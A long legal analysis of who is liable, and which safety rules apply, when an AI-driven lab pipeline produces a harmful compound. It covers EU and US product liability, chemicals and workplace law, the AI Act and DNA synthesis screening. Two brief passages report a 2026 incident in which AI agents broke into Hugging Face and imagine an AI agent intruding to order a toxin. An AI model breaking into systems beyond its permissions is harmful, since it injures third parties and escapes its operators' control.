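The customer has a strong claim against P. P is the manufacturer if it makes the coating or puts its name on the tin. It can't reduce the compensation by blaming S's simulator or U's lack of checks, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when third parties contributed to the harm. P can't exclude liability in its terms of sale either. But a court could reduce the award if the customer carelessly ignored P's instructions.

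If P is outside the EU, the customer can pursue the importer or P's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable. The customer has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and the liable company. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

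The label of component maker doesn't fit S and M well, because a *component* has to be integrated into the product or connected to it. The simulator isn't part of P's coating, but compound 212 is, so if L made the powder that went into the coating, L is the component maker. L could defend itself by proving that the coating was dangerous because of P's design or instructions, which would probably work if P had ordered 212 by name.

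The customer could instead argue that the simulator is a defective product. The directive does not require the injured person to have bought or used the simulator. But the customer would have to prove that the wrong score led to the asthma, even though U ordered the powder and P decided to sell the coating without testing it properly. P had the score in its file, and evidence that P relied on it would help prove the link.

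If the customer wins against both P and S, they are jointly and severally liable, and P could seek a contribution from S under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance to waive this right if it builds a small company's software into its own product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and that Germany considered its contract law sufficient. The provision wouldn't help S anyway, because the simulator isn't built into the coating.

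### The technician's claim

When the technician breathed in the powder, P hadn't yet sold anything. L had made 212, but a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in a commercial activity. The technician's lawyer could argue that L did this because it was a business that handled the powder for money, but making a substance isn't obviously the same as using it.

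The result is rather arbitrary. If L had delivered the powder to U and a student there had inhaled it, L would probably have placed it on the market. Because the technician was exposed to the same powder a little earlier, he or she has to base a claim on another defective product.

| Product | Manufacturer | Already on the market or in commercial use? | Main difficulty for the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
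| Powder of 212 | L | Probably not | L had not yet supplied it to anyone |
| Dispenser and enclosure | The equipment maker, or L if it built them | Yes | Proving that they were unsafe as well as unreliable |
| Toxicity simulator | S | Yes | Proving that a wrong score is a defect in the software |
| AI model | M | Yes | M expected others to check its proposals |
| Instructions for the robots | The integrator, or perhaps U | Only if someone supplied or used them commercially | The instructions may have worked exactly as intended |

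A dispenser that jams is a nuisance, but an enclosure that opens while toxic dust is still in the air may be defective. The maker could have fitted a lock that released only after the fans had cleared the dust. Foreseeable use includes some human error. The recitals specifically mention machine users who lose concentration, and opening a jammed machine is more predictable than that.

L counts as the manufacturer if it built the equipment for itself. The technician would then be suing their own employer, and national rules on workplace injury compensation could complicate the claim.

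The technician's claim against S is arguably stronger than the customer's, because the technician's powder came straight from the automated pipeline, while P's decision to sell the coating came between the score and the customer's injury. The claim against S also matters more to the technician, who has no manufacturer like P to sue.

### Getting and using the evidence

Neither claimant is likely to know how the simulator works. The directive leaves the burden of proof on them but helps them in several ways.

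A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in a form people can understand. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling existing evidence. For example, S might have to produce a table of its error rates by chemical family.

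If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court must presume that its product was defective. However, the directive imposes the duty to disclose only on defendants and doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. A customer who sues only P can get P's file on the coating, but that file probably doesn't include S's validation results. The customer may have to sue S just to see them.

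Courts must also presume a defect in two other situations. The first is when the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the law required L's equipment to keep a log and the manufacturer provided no means of doing so, that could be enough. The second is when the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, such as when a glass bottle explodes. The technician could point to the jam, but would have to show that it caused the injury.

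Once a claimant proves that a product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Asthma is the typical result of inhaling a respiratory sensitiser, so if the customer proved that 212 is a sensitiser, they would have established most of their claim.

A last rule covers cases that are still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, especially because of scientific or technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*. If experts think there is a 60% chance that the simulator's treatment of 212's family was defective, that might not satisfy a court that normally requires a high degree of certainty, but it could be enough under this rule. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely", so courts in different countries may well disagree. The recitals add that claimants shouldn't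 have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that they face excessive difficulties.

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. S could produce tests showing that its simulator performed as well on this family as on others, or P could show that the customer had asthma before buying the coating.

National laws may strengthen or weaken the directive's help for claimants in proving their case. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft also ruled out fines for refusing to disclose evidence.

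### When the simulator was the means of discovery

P can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. P would say that tests of 212 in a specialised toxicity simulator showed no problems.

That isn't enough, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what P knew or what S's simulator could detect. If another company's simulator would have flagged 212, the defence probably fails. It also fails if an ordinary laboratory test would have revealed the problem, even if nobody had run that test on 212.

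It matters that the test is what someone *could* have discovered, because a discovery pipeline makes compounds that nobody knows anything about. If a defect counted as undiscoverable just because no data existed, P would have a defence for every new compound and would be safest from liability if it tested none of them.

The defence might still succeed for a sensitiser. Toxicologists have long lacked an officially accepted test for chemicals that cause asthma, although most known examples also test positive for skin allergy. If 212 would have passed the skin tests, P may be able to prove that no available method would have found the defect. P's customers would then bear the losses from a discovery that P had hoped to profit from.

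The customer's lawyer could answer that the risk was known, because everybody knew that the simulator missed some hazardous compounds. An English judge accepted a similar argument in 2001, in a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period the case covered, doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but had no test to show which bags. The judge held that the defence wasn't available once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag.

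The comparison is inexact because the infected bags differed from normal ones, whereas every tin of P's coating contains 212. Doctors also knew that the danger was hepatitis, while P knew only that some compounds from the pipeline might be harmful in some way. As with foreseeability in negligence, a suspicion that general would cover almost every new chemical. It seems more sensible to ask whether people knew that 212's chemical family might cause asthma, and whether they knew that S's simulator was bad at detecting that risk.

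The date also matters, because the technician became ill before the customer did. A diagnosis linking the technician's illness to 212 would make the defect much easier to discover, and if it was available before the customer's tin went on the market, P would struggle to use the defence. P might object that L had kept the diagnosis in a private medical file. In a 1997 case about the British version of the defence, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that knowledge has to be accessible. Its adviser's example of inaccessible knowledge was research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. P's position is less sympathetic, because it could have asked L whether anyone handling the powder had fallen ill.

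The relevant period is longer for S, which can update its simulator and so may keep control of the product long after the first sale. If researchers publish evidence of a weakness during that time, S can't defend itself by saying it couldn't have found the weakness earlier.

Member states can also restrict the defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that were keeping it, some with exceptions, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Finland's draft, like its existing law, didn't include it. A Finnish customer could therefore win a claim against P that a German customer would lose on the same facts.

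### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner uses that property exclusively for work. If the coating ruined a professional painter's spray gun and gave the painter asthma, the painter could claim for the asthma but not for the gun.

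The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so P can't use it to recover from S the cost of recalling its tins. Case B is also outside the directive, because the other research group lost time and money over the invented measurements but nobody was injured. The directive covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, so research data wouldn't count. Those affected may still have a claim in contract or under other national rules.

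The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If S were a group of academics who put their simulator online for free, they wouldn't be liable as manufacturers, but a company that built it into a commercial laboratory system could be liable for defects in the simulator. If U had just downloaded the simulator and used it, an injured technician would have one fewer party to sue.

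### Product liability in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts often follow the product liability volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), which defines three kinds of defect.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a contaminated batch. The coating in Case A has no such defect, because it contains what P meant it to contain.

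A *design defect* exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Claimants often have to hire an engineer to devise an alternative. Here, L's robots have already tested other compounds, and the analysis agent has ranked them. If compound 87 performed nearly as well as 212 and is harmless, the ranking is strong evidence for the customer. To show a *warning defect*, the customer would argue that P should have told people to wear a respirator when sanding.

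The main difference from Europe is who has to prove what could have been known. The Restatement refers to *foreseeable* risks in design and warning cases, so the customer generally has to show that P could have known about the danger. In the EU, P has to prove that nobody could have known in order to avoid liability. Some US courts have been stricter on producers. In 1982 New Jersey's highest court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers they said were undiscoverable, but it soon limited that decision largely to the facts of the case.

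The *component-parts doctrine* protects suppliers whose parts are used in someone else's dangerous product. A component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished design. A company that sold P an ordinary solvent would normally not be liable. If S's staff had helped P choose 212 for the coating, they might have taken part in the design, but it is hard to argue that the simulator is a component of a tin of coating.

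The doctrine protects suppliers less when their materials injure workers directly. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), a metal foundry worker developed lung disease and sued the companies that had supplied the metals and other materials. California's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine because the materials themselves had allegedly hurt him when his employer used them as intended. If L shipped 212 to P and one of P's factory workers developed asthma, that worker could make the same argument against L.

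#### Is AI software a product?

The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible personal property but includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by readers of a mushroom guide who needed liver transplants after picking and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one.

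A later case involved a tool more like S's simulator, and its outcome is worse for the technician. New Jersey judges used a scoring tool to help decide whom to release before trial. A man released under this system allegedly killed someone a few days later, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the tool. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the tool wasn't a product, partly because information and recommendations aren't products. The foundation also hadn't distributed the tool commercially, so a company that sells a simulator is in a weaker position than the foundation was.

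In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

These cases suggest that the technician should frame a claim against S as a complaint about the simulator's design, because it gives normal-looking scores to compounds that it can't assess. An obvious alternative is to flag those compounds. Claiming only that the score for 212 was wrong sounds like a complaint about information.

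#### Two bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. It covers defective design and failure to warn, and companies that deploy an AI system could be liable if they substantially modified or misused it. The bill would help the technician rebut the argument that a score is only information.

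Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their tools to serve clients, provided the developers publish specified information about how their systems work and where they fail. If the Act covered a simulator like S's, S would have a strong reason to disclose the simulator's weaknesses. But the technician could lose a claim against S because of a warning that only the investigator received.

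Neither bill appears to have become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over testing

The European Commission originally proposed a second law alongside the product directive, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have helped people bring *negligence* claims involving AI. In some circumstances, a court would have presumed that a company's breach of its duty of care had led to an AI system's harmful output. If S had carelessly skipped a required test, the technician might not have had to prove that the omission led to the wrong score.

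In 2024 the European Parliament's research service recommended a law that was broader than the proposed AI Liability Directive and included strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Axel Voss, the centre-right German member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, argued for harmonising the liability laws of 27 countries. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that he was also willing to drop the proposal if it added no value. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

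On 22 October 2026, the argument resumed in the European Parliament. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and called for an AI liability act that also covers testing and development.

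Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had floated a similar idea, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. The rules he had in mind would apply to developers of AI that is able to launch cyberattacks without human direction. Altman raised the idea after a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which aren't yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of Parliament think neither the public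 nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments go wrong.

The Hugging Face incident supports van Sparrentak's case better than the phone charger does. The new product directive will soon treat a commercial AI system much like a charger, but a model that a company is still testing may not count as being on the market, and Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive anyway because it is a company. Kokalari's answer doesn't address this, since the AI Act relies mainly on safety duties and fines, and a fine doesn't compensate the victim. A better argument for waiting is that nobody has yet seen how courts will apply the product directive, and ordinary negligence law still covers some of what it leaves out.

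Like Hugging Face, the technician was hurt by something still in development. But an act covering the testing of AI systems might not help the technician, because M and S had finished testing their software and were selling it. The untested product was the powder. To cover the technician, the law would have to apply to substances a company makes for testing, whether or not an AI system chose them.

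## Safety rules for new substances, machines and laboratory staff

Unlike liability law, safety law gives companies duties before anyone gets hurt, and authorities can enforce them with inspections, recalls and fines.

Each duty starts at a particular point between L's first synthesis of compound 212 and P's sale of the coating. The main laws on new chemicals are the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in the US and a regulation called REACH in the EU. Both ask little of researchers and much more of sellers, whereas workplace law protects the technician from the first gram. (Pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons have stricter rules of their own.)

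| Step in Case A | Main duty in the US | Main duty in the EU | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L installs its robots | Guards on dangerous machines | Safety assessment of the machinery | L as employer (US); manufacturer or integrator (EU) |
| L makes the first powder | Qualified supervision, careful handling | No registration below one tonne a year | L |
| The technician opens the enclosure | Training, protective equipment, medical care | Risk assessment, protective measures | L |
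| L ships 212 to U | Written notice that it is only for research | Label, if L has evidence of a hazard | L |
| P prepares to sell the coating | Notice to the government before manufacture | Registration from one tonne a year; risk analysis of the product | P, or L for the compound |
| The customer falls ill | Report to the authorities | Report to the authorities, and a recall if the coating is dangerous | P |

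### Making the first batch

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must normally notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. A pipeline that makes new compounds every night couldn't work under that rule, but TSCA exempts small quantities made solely for research and development. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that nobody has to apply for the exemption, but anyone who relies on it must be able to prove they qualify.

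These rules do not cover university research for non-commercial purposes. The agency explained in the Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, that research is commercial if a company funds it and keeps the patent rights, but not if the company makes a gift with no conditions. U might therefore be exempt if P had no part in the project at the start. L sells its services, so it should not assume that it is exempt.

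EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024) sets three main conditions. The manufacturer may make only small quantities for research, must tell the people who work with the substance about any health risks it has reason to suspect, and must have a qualified person use the substance or directly supervise its use.

"Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs. EPA's *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986) gives examples ranging from a pound of dye additive to 80,000 barrels of shale oil from a pilot plant. The limit applies to each substance separately, so a pipeline could make a gram each of 100,000 new compounds and stay within it. Based on the earlier arithmetic, a run of that size will probably produce something hazardous, but nobody has to tell the EPA how many compounds there are.

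REACH has the same gap. A company must register a substance only if it makes or imports at least a tonne of it a year, and a gram is a millionth of that. Even above a tonne, a company can get a five-year exemption for research on products and processes if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency and lists the customers taking part.

The American condition about health risks is more useful to the technician. A manufacturer normally has to review what it already knows about a substance, including any warnings from suppliers. A laboratory can skip this review if it uses prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity, and the EPA's 1986 guidance advises such laboratories to follow procedures meant for *known* toxic substances. S's low score could be a reason to make 212, but L should still have handled the substance as if it were toxic and kept people from breathing it in.

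### A qualified supervisor for an empty room

The legal term for the person in the third condition is *technically qualified individual*. According to EPA's *What is the definition of a "technically qualified individual"?*, this person must be able to understand the substance's risks and be responsible for enforcing safe methods and for any safety assessments and clearances the work needs.

The 1986 guidance requires this person to supervise every stage directly, but they don't have to be physically present or hold a professional certificate, and several people can share the job. L can therefore leave its robots running overnight, but it can't make an AI model the supervisor, because the definition requires a person.

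It is less clear what the person has to know. If M's model proposes 212 at 2 a.m. and the robots start making it at 3, no qualified person will hear of it until the morning, so it is hard to see who understood its risks. L could reply that its supervisor approved the general type of compound and the reaction conditions, much as a professor approves a student's project without inspecting every flask. That seems reasonable while the model keeps to familiar chemistry, but less so once it proposes compounds unlike any the supervisor had in mind.

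The rule also doesn't limit how many compounds one person can supervise or set a deadline for that person to respond to an alarm. In 1986, the number of chemists at the bench limited how many compounds there were to supervise. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues now regard checking candidates, rather than producing them, as the bottleneck in autonomous science. No published EPA guidance appears to address robotic laboratories.

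A supervisor can oversee work at a distance by setting limits that software enforces. *Safe-SDL* borrows the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, a written description of the conditions in which a system may operate. The software would simulate each operation first and abort it if the result broke a limit. This should work well for temperatures, pressures and chemicals known to react badly together. It wouldn't identify 212 as a sensitiser, because nobody can set a limit for an unknown property. But a supervisor could still require a timed lock on the enclosure for any powder.

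To enforce such a rule, the supervisor needs authority at L, which the investigator at U doesn't have. L's chemists have that authority but may know little about 212. L should therefore appoint one of them as supervisor, and U should send that person the structures and everything S has disclosed about its simulator's weaknesses.

### The technician's employer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a standard for laboratories since 1990. An employer must write a chemical hygiene plan, appoint a chemical hygiene officer to help carry it out, train staff, keep fume hoods working and offer medical attention to anyone who develops symptoms of exposure. EU employers have similar duties under a 1998 directive on chemicals at work.

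Under the OSHA standard, if a laboratory produces a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous. If the composition is known and the chemical is for the laboratory's own use, the employer must instead determine whether it is hazardous. L knows the exact structure of 212, so the second rule applies, and L could consult S's score and wrongly conclude that 212 is not hazardous.

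Because L makes 212 for an outside customer, it must also follow OSHA's rules on labels and safety data sheets. Those rules too rely on existing evidence and don't require toxicity testing. Guidance attached to the laboratory standard recommends treating substances of unknown toxicity as toxic, but it is only advice. TSCA puts more pressure on L, since a laboratory can skip the review of health risks only if it controls exposure.

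### The prosecution at UCLA

Breaking safety rules can also be a crime. On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring *tert*-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air. The plastic syringe came apart, and the spray ignited. Sangji wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

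That May, California's workplace safety agency fined UCLA $32,000 after concluding that Sangji lacked proper training and should have been wearing a lab coat, according to AP's *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*. The Daily Bruin (2012), UCLA's student newspaper, reports that prosecutors did not file criminal charges until 27 December 2011, when they charged the university's governing board (the Regents) and Sangji's supervisor, chemistry professor Patrick Harran.

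Harran faced four felony counts of wilfully violating state health and safety standards and up to four and a half years in prison. The Los Angeles Times (2018) describes the case as probably the first US prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory. Prosecutors accused him of failing to provide proper safety training, require protective clothing and have an effective injury-prevention programme. Harran and UCLA answered that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had been trained in the procedure and had chosen not to wear protective gear.

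Neither case went to trial. In July 2012 prosecutors dropped three felony counts against the Regents, who agreed to improve safety and endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In June 2014 Harran reached an agreement that suspended the charges for five years in return for 800 hours of community service, summer teaching and a $10,000 payment to a burns centre. Sangji's family called the deal "barely a slap on the wrist". Harran acknowledged in court that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel".

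A judge dismissed the charges on 6 September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. No court decided whether Harran had committed a crime, so the case isn't a precedent for convicting a professor.

The Harran case shows where prosecutors might look after an accident like Case A. The prosecutors in that case built it on training, clothing and management rather than on whether Harran could have predicted that a syringe would come apart. L's managers would be in a similar position if they knew that the dispensers jammed and still sent people in without respirators.

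The investigator at U would face much less legal risk than Harran did, because the technician works for L. If the investigator had chosen 212 and told an assistant at U to make it, U and perhaps the investigator personally would have had a duty to train and protect that assistant. Sending the same order to a cloud laboratory shifts most of this duty to people who probably know less about the compound.

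### The robots and their enclosure

EU law requires the manufacturer of a machine to assess its hazards before it reaches a laboratory. The assessment must cover the machine's whole life, including maintenance and foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer must protect people from dangerous substances that the machine gives off. Both a 2006 directive and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces it on 20 January 2027, impose these duties. The maker of L's enclosure should therefore have considered what a technician might inhale while clearing a jam.

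The regulation also deals with part of the many-hands problem. Several machines connected to work as a whole legally count as one machine, and whoever assembled it is the manufacturer. An integrator who joined the dispenser to the enclosure couldn't excuse a dangerous combination by pointing out that each part was safe alone. If L built the line for its own use, L is the manufacturer.

There is a research exemption here too, but it covers only machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig that a student at U built for one experiment might qualify, but L's permanent commercial line almost certainly wouldn't.

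The regulation requires an independent body to check the design of some systems that use machine learning to keep people safe. These could include software that learns when to stop a robot arm near a person. The regulation also requires records of changes to safety software and of the decisions the software makes. Those records are meant for the authorities, and the regulation gives an injured technician no right to see them.

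### When research leaves the AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and two of its exemptions matter for a discovery pipeline. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service *solely* for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development of an AI system before it is placed on the market or put into service.

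M's general-purpose model doesn't qualify for the first exemption, because M didn't develop it only for science. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of such models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. S has a better case for the exemption if it sells its simulator only to researchers. But if S also markets the simulator to companies like P for deciding whether a product is safe to sell, research is no longer the simulator's sole purpose.

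The second exemption ends when U starts using the pipeline for its intended purpose, even if U never sells it. After that, U would have to rely on the first exemption. Testing in "real-world conditions" also falls outside the second exemption, but the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The technician in Case A gets asthma in the laboratory, where the drafters evidently thought a mistake would do little harm to the public.

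A system that falls outside the exemptions may still avoid the heaviest duties, because those apply only to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists tools for managing workers and AI-based safety components of products among its examples of such systems. A simulator that ranks molecules doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's categories, even when a wrong score can lead to injury. Software that keeps a robot arm away from people is more likely to fit, as is a program that assigns technicians to night shifts based on their past behaviour.

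Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety laws. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these fixed dates replaced a proposal to link the start to whether the supporting rules were ready, and that the new regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation.

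So if Case A happened in the EU today, workplace and machinery law would apply whether a chemist or a model had chosen 212. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply to any part of the pipeline.

### From research to sale

The US research exemption ends when P wants to sell the coating. The EPA must receive a notice before P can sell 212 as paint, even if production has stopped and P is selling only what is left over from the experiments. If P hires L to make 212 and specifies the compound, the amount and the basic process, P must normally submit the notice.

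The rules make an exception for finished objects. In 1986 the agency explained that a company needed no notice to sell a car it had painted with an experimental coating during genuine research, but could not sell the same paint in a can. A customer sanding the car could inhale much the same dust as one sanding a surface painted from the can.

P must hand over the health data it has or controls, but it doesn't have to run new tests before filing a notice, so a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested 212. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding about a new chemical's risks before manufacture can begin, and it can demand tests or impose restrictions. Its chemists also compare new structures with known ones, which could reveal the weakness that S's simulator missed.

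If P needs no more than 10,000 kilograms a year, it can instead use a quicker route that requires 30 days' notice, under EPA's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*. The agency can refuse if the substance may cause serious acute or chronic effects. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that both houses of Congress held hearings on draft amendments to TSCA early in the year, then postponed them as the midterm elections approached.

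In the EU, P might be able to start selling without registering 212. REACH requires registration from one tonne of a substance a year, and if 212 makes up 2% of the coating, P would reach that threshold at 50 tonnes of coating a year. Registration at one tonne requires information on skin allergy, which might have given a hint about 212. P must label known hazards at any volume, but this duty doesn't cover hazards that nobody has found.

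The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, covers some of the remaining risks. It requires consumer products to be safe, except where more specific EU rules already deal with a risk. Manufacturers it covers must analyse a product's risks and keep the analysis on file. A simulator's score alone would be a weak risk analysis for a coating that people will sand in their garages.

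Once P learns of the customer's asthma, it must report the accident without undue delay. If the coating is dangerous, P must warn customers and recall it, and authorities can order a recall if P doesn't act. In a recall, P must generally offer customers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund.

Reporting the technician's illness could have prevented the customer's. TSCA requires manufacturers to tell the EPA about information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk, and research chemicals aren't exempt. If a doctor linked the technician's asthma to 212, L would probably have to report it. The EPA publishes many of these reports, and a published report would also weaken any development risk defence that P raised in Europe.

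### Rules that name one person

If P does order a toxicity test to satisfy a regulator, the test usually has to follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for safety studies. The laboratory must appoint a *study director*, one scientist responsible overall for how the study runs and what its report contains. The director can delegate work, even to people at other sites, but not that responsibility. A separate quality assurance unit inspects the study and reports to management, so the unit has some of the independence that Thompson wanted for overseers.

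A study director for the test of 212 would have to account for a missing measurement or an unexplained change to the protocol. Nobody has this job during the pipeline's earlier screening, because Good Laboratory Practice applies to studies for regulators, not to exploratory research. Giving the investigator the title wouldn't achieve much, because a study director follows a written plan for one study, while the investigator may be running 100,000 compounds through someone else's software.

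In a drug trial, one person or organisation, the *sponsor*, is in charge and takes responsibility for starting the trial. The sponsor is often a drug company. (In chemical testing under TSCA, EPA's *Procedures Governing Testing Consent Agreements and Test Rules* uses the same word for whoever designs, directs and finances the test.) A drug trial's sponsor often hires contractors to recruit patients, monitor hospitals and analyse data, so it faces much the same division of labour as U.

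Under US drug rules, a sponsor can transfer its duties to a contractor in writing, and the contractor then answers to the regulator for them. Any duty that the written transfer doesn't cover stays with the sponsor, so none is left unassigned. In Case A, S agreed to score the compounds and L agreed to make them, but nobody agreed to look at 212 individually before the robots started. If U were the sponsor and that review were one of its duties, U would have been responsible for it.

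## Rules for dangerous biological and chemical outputs

Compound 212 made two people ill, and the companies in the pipeline could probably afford to compensate them. A pathogen or a nerve agent could do far more damage than any laboratory can pay for, so the threat of being sued gives the laboratory too little reason to be careful. Suppose a laboratory has one chance in 100,000 each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so spending $50,000 a year on screening that removed most of the risk would be well worth it. But a laboratory with assets of $50 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 a year and it would save money by not screening. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities wouldn't change this, because the laboratory still can't pay more than it has. This is a good reason to require checks before anyone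 makes or ships the product.

A vaccine company and an attacker might order the same stretch of DNA, so somebody has to check the customer as well as the product. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people capabilities that once required a state programme.

An example, the unread design, illustrates who has to check what. Suppose the coating in the invented pipeline needs an enzyme to harden it. M's model designs several hundred enzymes overnight. The pipeline orders DNA for them from a synthesis company, D, and L's robots use the DNA to make the proteins. One of the proteins turns out to be a potent toxin. The investigator asked only for an enzyme, and nobody read its sequence before L made it.

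### Accident, misuse and intrusion

If a pipeline produces a dangerous design that nobody reads, any resulting harm is an accident. Criminal weapons laws generally depend on what someone knew or intended, so they mostly don't apply, and anyone who got hurt would rely on workers' compensation, negligence or product liability.

Suppose a customer of L deliberately orders the toxin and lies about its purpose. Under US federal law, the customer could face up to life in prison for making a toxin for use as a weapon, and up to ten years for possessing one of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. M, D and L don't become accomplices just because the customer used their services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their platforms as any other user could.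 L is closer to the crime than Twitter was, because its robots make the toxin, but a court would still consider what L knew.

The victims could also sue for carelessness. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company that had allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998, partly because the company couldn't have foreseen the bombers' crime. That defence would be weaker for D if it had a duty to screen orders, since criminal customers are the main reason for screening.

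In a third version, an outsider steals the investigator's password and orders the toxin through U's account. D and L have correctly verified their customer, which is U, and this doesn't help at all. The outsider is guilty of the crime, but U may be liable if the whole research group shared the password. L may be liable if the order looked nothing like U's usual ones and nobody called to ask. (If the intruder were an AI agent, as in the Hugging Face incident, there might be no criminal, and the victims would have to sue whoever ran the agent.)

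### Who has to check the order

The model provider, M, has few duties here. No US federal law appears to require a model provider to check who its customers are or what they design. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help with biological or chemical weapons. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. These duties concern the model as a whole, so M could fulfil them without anyone there seeing the unread design. Some companies also block individual requests that look dangerous, but generally under their own policies.

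D, the synthesis company, has the most to do, although screening began as voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace it to episodes such as the 2006 purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that hadn't properly vetted the buyer. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days. The replacement took a year and a half, and some researchers didn't know which rules applied in the meantime, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

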